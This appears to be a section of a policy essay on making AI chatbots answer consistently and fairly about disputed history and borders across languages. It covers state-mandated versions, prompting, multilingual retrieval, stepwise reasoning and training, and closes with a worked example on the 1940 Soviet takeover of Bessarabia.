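Map companies have dealt with conflicting official versions for years. Google draws undisputed borders as solid grey lines and disputed ones as dashed grey lines. But The Week's *Google Maps marks Kashmir's outlines as disputed when seen from outside India* (2020) reports that Google's map showed Kashmir as fully Indian to users in India, while users elsewhere saw a dotted line. Google responded that its local products show a country's position because local law requires it. Search Engine Roundtable quotes a member of Google's maps team who had earlier given a similar explanation and added that the global map shows the claims of all sides.

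Google and Apple also showed Crimea as Russian to users in Russia, as PhoneArena's *Google Maps could show political borders based on geographical location* reports. In WGBH's *Google Maps displays Crimean border differently in Russia, US*, the journalist John Gravois counts more than 30 national versions of Google's map. Other mapmakers showed everyone the same map. Gravois contrasts Google's versions with National Geographic's map, which marked the border and shaded Crimea differently from both Russia and Ukraine.

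The precedent shows that a company can confine a state's version to that state's territory. It is less helpful as a guide to honesty, because an Indian user who sees a solid line can't tell that people in other countries see a dotted one. This omission is harder to excuse in a chatbot than on a map, because a chatbot has room to add a sentence of explanation.

### When a state demands its own version

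A developer should first check what the law actually demands. A ban on Holocaust denial costs an accurate model almost nothing, although the developer may need to check that the law allows it to quote deniers for teaching. The Russian law is harder to obey, because it can punish a true statement about 1939. An order to state something false is worse still, because the model can't satisfy it by staying silent. In the last two cases, the developer has four choices:

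| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Comply in that country | The service survives and local staff are safe | Users mistake the state's version for the model's own answer |
| Comply and tell users | Users know they should look elsewhere | The state may forbid the notice, and the fact is still missing |
| Decline to answer there | The model states nothing false | Users also lose the facts that nobody disputes |
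| Leave the country | The company doesn't spread the state's version | Users lose the whole service, and the remaining chatbots may all follow the state |

Google tried two of these approaches in China. From 2006, it told users of its Chinese search page when it had removed results because of local law. In 2010 it stopped censoring results and sent users to its Hong Kong site, which the Chinese government then restricted. A company can also keep its usual text and wait for the state to act, as Wikipedia did in Turkey, where the government blocked it from 2017 until January 2020.

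Where the law forbids a true statement, the best of the four options is usually to leave it out and tell users that something has been omitted. People then know about the gap and keep a service they may need for schoolwork or medical questions. Where a state orders a false statement, the model should decline the question. If the state also bans refusals and notices, the company should leave, because staying would mean deceiving users on the state's behalf. Danger to local employees can justify leaving quickly or staying silent for a time, but not giving a false account of a massacre.

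Whichever choice the company makes, it should apply the restriction only to users in that country. A Russian speaker in Riga should get the full answer about 1939.

### Telling users that versions differ

A button that shows a translation of the answer given in another language would be enough for anyone curious about the differences. It would also let historians and journalists catch differences that the developer missed. Users don't need a warning that the Korean answer explains Kono and the Japanese one doesn't. If every answer carried such a warning, people would soon stop reading them.

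When a law restricts what a model can state, the answer itself should include a notice giving the restricted subject and the reason. For example, the notice could read, "Russian law limits what this service can state about the Soviet Union's actions in Poland in 1939. Users in other countries get a fuller answer." A line in the terms of service that "content may vary by region" would not help a pupil who is about to copy the answer into an essay. The company should also publish a list of the subjects it restricts in each country, so people outside the country can see what the state has demanded even if users inside it can't.

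## Building the behaviour into a model

A developer who has decided what a model should tell Romanian and Russian users about 1940 can implement that decision in four ways. Changing the system instructions takes minutes. Retrieving sources in each country's language requires a search system, having the model answer in several steps uses more computing for each answer, and training the model requires people to write and review examples.

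### System instructions

Vague instructions do little. Telling models to be unbiased hardly changed which national account they chose in Salnikov and colleagues' tests.

More specific instructions have done better. Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026), in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, tested four of them on the Night Attack of 1462, when Vlad the Impaler, ruler of Wallachia in what is now Romania, raided the camp of the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II. They took conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles and had a model summarise them. A model judge then scored the summaries from 0 to 1:

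| Instruction | Neutrality | Disagreement preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the conflict, name who claims what, and don't resolve it | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The plain instruction failed because the model tried to resolve the conflict, often by choosing one side's version of whether the attack succeeded. The other three instructions did about equally well, since differences of 0.05 from one event mean little. The last instruction also had an advantage in the scoring, because the researchers defined a neutral summary as one that reports the disagreement and attributes each claim, which is almost the same as the instruction itself.

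Creanga and colleagues acknowledge that preserving a conflict can produce false balance when one side is wrong, and recommend combining attribution with fact-checking. The instruction should therefore apply only to claims that historians dispute.

Instructions can also make answers less detailed and more simplistic, and a developer who measures only neutrality would miss this. *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2025) tested PaLM 2, an old Google model, on controversial American topics such as the drinking age. An added instruction raised the share of neutral answers from 40% to 81%. But the share with supporting details fell from 56% to 37%, and the share that oversimplified the issue rose from 37% to 58%.

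### Retrieval in every claimant's language

A model that searches only in the language of the question may find only one nation's historians. Creanga and colleagues collected 119 citations from the Romanian, Hungarian and English Wikipedia articles on the Battle of Posada, which Wallachia and Hungary fought in 1330. Only two sources appeared in more than one edition. A Gemini model classified which side each citation supported, and the rest were neutral or contested:

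| Edition | Citations supporting the Romanian account (%) | Citations supporting the Hungarian account (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 91.1 | 2.2 |
| Hungarian | 23.1 | 25.0 |
| English | 31.8 | 0 |

Human annotators mostly agreed with these labels (kappa of 0.75 to 0.85), although they were native speakers who might share their nations' views. Romanian editors naturally cite books in Romanian, and the researchers had no uncontested event for comparison, so the small overlap may be normal for Wikipedia. Either way, a search in Romanian alone would return an article with many references that nearly all support one side.

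Wikipedia's accounts also change. The researchers scored 29 versions of articles on the Night Attack and on the Soviet takeover of Bessarabia, a region of eastern Romania, in 1940. The versions date from 2005 to 2024, and higher scores are more pro-Romanian:

| Article | Earlier score | Score in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Night Attack, Romanian | 85 (2020) | 72 |
| Night Attack, Turkish | 70 | 65 |
| Night Attack, English | 70 | 70 |
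| Bessarabia, Romanian | 76 (2010) | 55 |
| Bessarabia, Russian | 30 to 65 | 72 |

By 2024, the Russian article on Bessarabia scored as more pro-Romanian than the Romanian one. The researchers speculate that Russian editors became more critical of Soviet expansion after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The scores are a rough guide, because they partly reflect the model's confidence in its label rather than the article's slant. Omissions are easier to interpret. The Russian article hardly mentioned Soviet deportations for two decades, and mentioned them only slightly in 2024. The Turkish article on the Night Attack put more emphasis on Vlad's cruelty than the Romanian one (80 against 60).

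*Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) measured how retrieval changes a model's answers. Its benchmark, BordIRlines, adds Wikipedia passages in 49 languages to the BorderLines questions about disputed territories. With passages only in the language of the question, GPT-4o's consistency across languages fell slightly, from 79.9% without retrieval to 77.2%, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 78.6% to 71.7%. The consistency of Command-R, a model trained for retrieval, rose from 64.2% to 74.3%, and to 78.7% when the passages came from all the claimants' languages. The relative gap between Command-R's answers in the controlling country's language and in the other claimants' languages fell from 28.7% without retrieval to 5.9%.

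Searching in every language doesn't guarantee a mix of languages in the results. When the question was in English, about 94% of the retrieved passages were too, so a developer should reserve places in the results for each claimant. The language of the question also changed how GPT-4o interpreted one neutral English passage about the Spratly Islands, which six governments claim. It assigned the islands to Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese and to China when asked in simplified Chinese.

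Wikipedia is a fairly easy test, because all its editions have a neutrality policy. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with articles from state media. Pooling the media of all the claimants made every model more consistent than using one country's media. But it produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia about who the territory belongs to, so a model can become more consistent but less accurate. The accuracy measure is biased towards Wikipedia, which is both the answer key and one of the sources compared, and the four models are old.

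Retrieving sources in every claimant's language could mean collecting every government's position. State media make up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages and 7.8% of the Belarusian pages in FineWeb-2. The English articles that states write for foreigners made answers differ most between languages. A developer should therefore choose the kinds of source as well as the languages, and prioritise historians' research over news agency reports.

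Even with a good source, a model can get a fact wrong. Werner (2026), in *AI's Personas and Historical Knowledge*, took five questions from the German-Polish textbook *Europa. Nasza historia* and put them in Polish to four systems:

- ChatGPT with its default settings gave accurate but obvious answers.
- ChatGPT with an instruction to act as an analytical researcher separated factual claims from value judgements most clearly.
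- NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, used the textbook and sounded most like one.
- An agentic system, which plans its own searches, used the same textbook and kept closest to what a school exercise asks for.

NotebookLM dated Stalin's turn to central planning to 1792 instead of 1927. The rest of the passage made sense, so a pupil might not have noticed. NotebookLM also used the most dramatic language, and its answer on Brexit referred to rebuilding the "national soul". Five answers from each system are too few to show how common such errors are, and none of the questions was about a German-Polish dispute. But a simple program could have caught the wrong date by checking that every number in an answer appears in the retrieved pages.

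### Making the model work in steps

*Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (Ranaldi et al., 2025) describes a method in which the model extracts the relevant passages from the retrieved pages, explains what each document claims and whether that bears on the question, weighs the arguments from a neutral perspective, and then gives a short answer.

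They tested these steps on BorderLines questions in English and in two claimants' languages. GPT-4o named the country that controls the territory in 66.6% of its answers without retrieval, 81.6% with ordinary retrieval and 100% with the steps. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 20 territories, or 60 answers across the three languages. A model that was wrong about one territory in ten would still get all 20 right about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰).

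The scoring is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a model to report disputes, because a model could get a perfect score by always naming whoever holds the land and never mentioning a rival claim. The result shows that working in steps can make answers consistent, but not that it makes them fair to both sides.

The steps also work better for some models than others. On ordinary factual questions in several languages, they raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 57.4% with plain retrieval to 64.8%, but Llama 3 8B's fell slightly, from 53.1% to 52.8%. Llama improved (to 58.5%) only after the researchers trained it on worked examples from GPT-4o. Splitting the steps into four requests brought little extra benefit, so a developer can start with a single request.

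### Training on examples

Training changes the model itself, so the behaviour no longer depends on an instruction. Hoffmann and colleagues had four expert writers produce 300 answers, some deliberately biased, and had annotators rate them for neutrality. They trained a small add-on to PaLM 2 to imitate the best answers and then to produce answers that would be rated highly. This training and the instruction together raised the share of neutral answers to 99%. Supporting details appeared in 85% of answers, and only 8% oversimplified. The model did equally well on 30 topics not in the training set.

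These figures come from a model judge that was right about 95% of the time, so the difference between 97% and 99% means little. The improvement over the instruction alone is much larger.

Writing the answers takes a manageable amount of time. Writers needed one to two hours to draft three neutral answers, so the 172 answers that counted as neutral, out of 300, would have taken about 57 to 115 hours before any reviewing. But the writers needed more revisions, and felt more distress, when a topic was personal to them, and the team dropped any answer that wasn't settled after two rounds of revision. Historians writing about their own nations' wars would often find the topic personal too, and dropping the answers they couldn't agree on would remove the disputes the model most needs to learn. They could instead write down the disagreement, as the German-Polish commission did for Silesia.

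A training set for history would also need a different definition of neutrality from the one Hoffmann and colleagues used. They excluded topics with a scientific consensus and did not rank scientific arguments above emotional ones. A model trained only on such examples might learn to give two sides to everything, so historians should include questions with one right answer, such as who carried out the Katyn massacre. The method is promising, but the most important test is whether it works with historians from opposing nations, and none of the training studies here used them.

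Another approach is to train a model to give matching answers to translated questions, as Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) do in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*. On general-knowledge questions, this raised the consistency of Qwen2.5 14B by 10.6 points and its accuracy in languages other than English by 9.6 points.

For contested events, this training can spread a wrong answer from one language to the other. With equal weights and perfect translation, the new probability of an answer is proportional to the product of its old probabilities in the two languages. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the model gives the correct one a 60% chance in Romanian and 5% in Russian. The products are 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03 for the correct answer and 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38 for the wrong one. After training, the correct answer has a 7% chance in both languages (0.03/0.41), because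 the model was more confident in the wrong answer in Russian than in the correct answer in Romanian.

Voting across languages has a similar weakness. Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026), in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*, ask a model the same question in eight languages and train it towards the most common answer. This raised agreement across languages by 0.07 to 0.10 on a kappa scale, more than the average gain from instructing the model to answer as a person of a given nationality. They designed the method for questions about everyday culture that have no correct answer. In a dispute between Romania and Russia, the model could be trained towards an answer that is common in the other six languages but not in Romanian or Russian.

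Training can also introduce a slant. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared base and chat versions of seven models and found that preferences between countries arose in post-training. The French model Mistral favoured France only when asked in French. The test forced models to choose between countries in invented scenarios, so it doesn't rule out Waight and colleagues' finding that pretraining text can slant answers too.

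In one commercial example, Perplexity, an AI search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove Chinese censorship. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that the company identified about 300 censored topics and collected 40,000 prompts in several languages, but did not disclose where its new answers came from. Perplexity's model page, *R1 1776*, calls the model unbiased and describes a test of more than 1,000 examples that measures how often it evades a question or gives a sanitised answer. A model could pass that test with answers that were just as one-sided in the other direction.

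### A procedure for answering

These findings suggest the following procedure. None of the studies tested the whole of it, and several steps rest only on reasoning:

| Step | What the model does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Retrieve | Searches separately for each claimant and reserves places for each | Tested for all claimants' languages together; the reserved places are only reasoned |
| 2. Extract | Lists the claims on each page with their sources | Tested as part of longer procedures |
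| 3. Match | Pairs claims about the same point and marks those that only one side mentions | Tested on the Night Attack for conflicting claims; the rest is only reasoned |
| 4. Sort | Decides from the evidence which claims are established | Only reasoned |
| 5. Write | States the shared core, then attributes the remaining differences | Attribution tested on the Night Attack; the shared core is only reasoned |
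| 6. Translate | Translates one finished text into each language | Only reasoned |
| 7. Compare | Translates the versions back and checks them against the list of claims | Only reasoned |

The model can do steps 2 to 4 in English, whatever the user's language. Ranaldi and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when models wrote their arguments in other languages. The quotations should stay in their original language so a reviewer can check them.

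### The procedure applied to Bessarabia

Suppose a user asks what happened in Bessarabia in 1940. Creanga and colleagues compared Romanian and Russian articles, but most of Bessarabia now belongs to Moldova and the rest to Ukraine. Moldova's official language is Romanian, so a search by language would mix Moldovan historians with Romanian ones. The model should search by country instead, covering Romania, Moldova, Ukraine and Russia.

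Extracting and matching the main claims gives a table like this:

| Point | Common Romanian account | Soviet account | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| How Romania got the region in 1918 | A regional assembly voted to join | Romania seized it while Russia was weak | State the vote and the presence of Romanian troops, and attribute the judgements |
| The German-Soviet pact of 1939 | Its secret protocol cleared the way | Officials denied until 1989 that the protocol existed | State the protocol as fact |
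| June 1940 | An ultimatum | A peaceful settlement | State the ultimatum as fact |
| What to call it | Occupation | Liberation or reunification | Describe the event, then attribute the names |
| The deportations of June 1941 | Prominent | Left out | State them as fact |

The deportations show why sorting has to follow matching. If the model kept only what both accounts mention, it would drop them, and if it attributed everything else, it would present them as a Romanian claim. Leaving something out isn't the same as disputing it, and Soviet records document the deportations. An answer could then read:

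> In June 1940 the Soviet Union, with its army massed on the border, gave Romania an ultimatum to hand over Bessarabia and northern Bukovina. Romania withdrew, and Soviet troops moved in from 28 June. Germany had declared in a secret protocol with the Soviet Union in August 1939 that it had no political interest in Bessarabia. In June 1941 the Soviet authorities deported about 30,000 people from the two regions. Romanian historians usually call the takeover an occupation and stress that a regional assembly had voted to join Romania in 1918. Soviet accounts called it a liberation and held that Romania had seized Bessarabia, since Romanian troops were already there when the assembly voted. Most of Bessarabia now belongs to Moldova, and the rest to Ukraine.

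The answer attributes the word "liberation" to Soviet accounts rather than to Russians in general, because the 2024 Russian Wikipedia article would be a counterexample to the broader claim. It still includes nothing from Moldovan or Ukrainian historians, so a reviewer should check whether their accounts differ on these points.

The words for actions need as much care in translation as the names. The Russian *prisoedinenie* means "joining" or "accession" and leaves out the threat of force. If the Russian version used it for the takeover, or turned "ultimatum" into "proposal", checking the dates and numbers would not catch the change. It would show up if a different model or a person translated the Russian version back into English.

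Running all seven steps for every question would be slow. For events that people often ask about, a developer can run the steps once, have historians from each country correct the list of claims, and store the result for the model to retrieve. The model then needs to run the steps only for less familiar events, and its answers about those will be less reliable.

### Signs that it has gone wrong

Some failures are easy to spot in the finished answers:

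- A number appears in none of the sources. The model may have averaged two estimates or miscopied a date, as with 1792.
- A claimant is missing. An answer about Bessarabia that mentions only Romania and Russia leaves out the two countries that hold the land today.
- A name or verb shifts in translation, so that one version has an "occupation" and the other an "accession".
- An established fact has turned into somebody's opinion, as in "according to Romanian historians, the Soviet authorities deported thousands".
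- Consistency has improved but accuracy hasn't. The versions may now share the same mistake.

A developer should look for these in open questions as well as in the ones used to build the system, and rerun the audit in every language after changing the instructions, the search system or the model.
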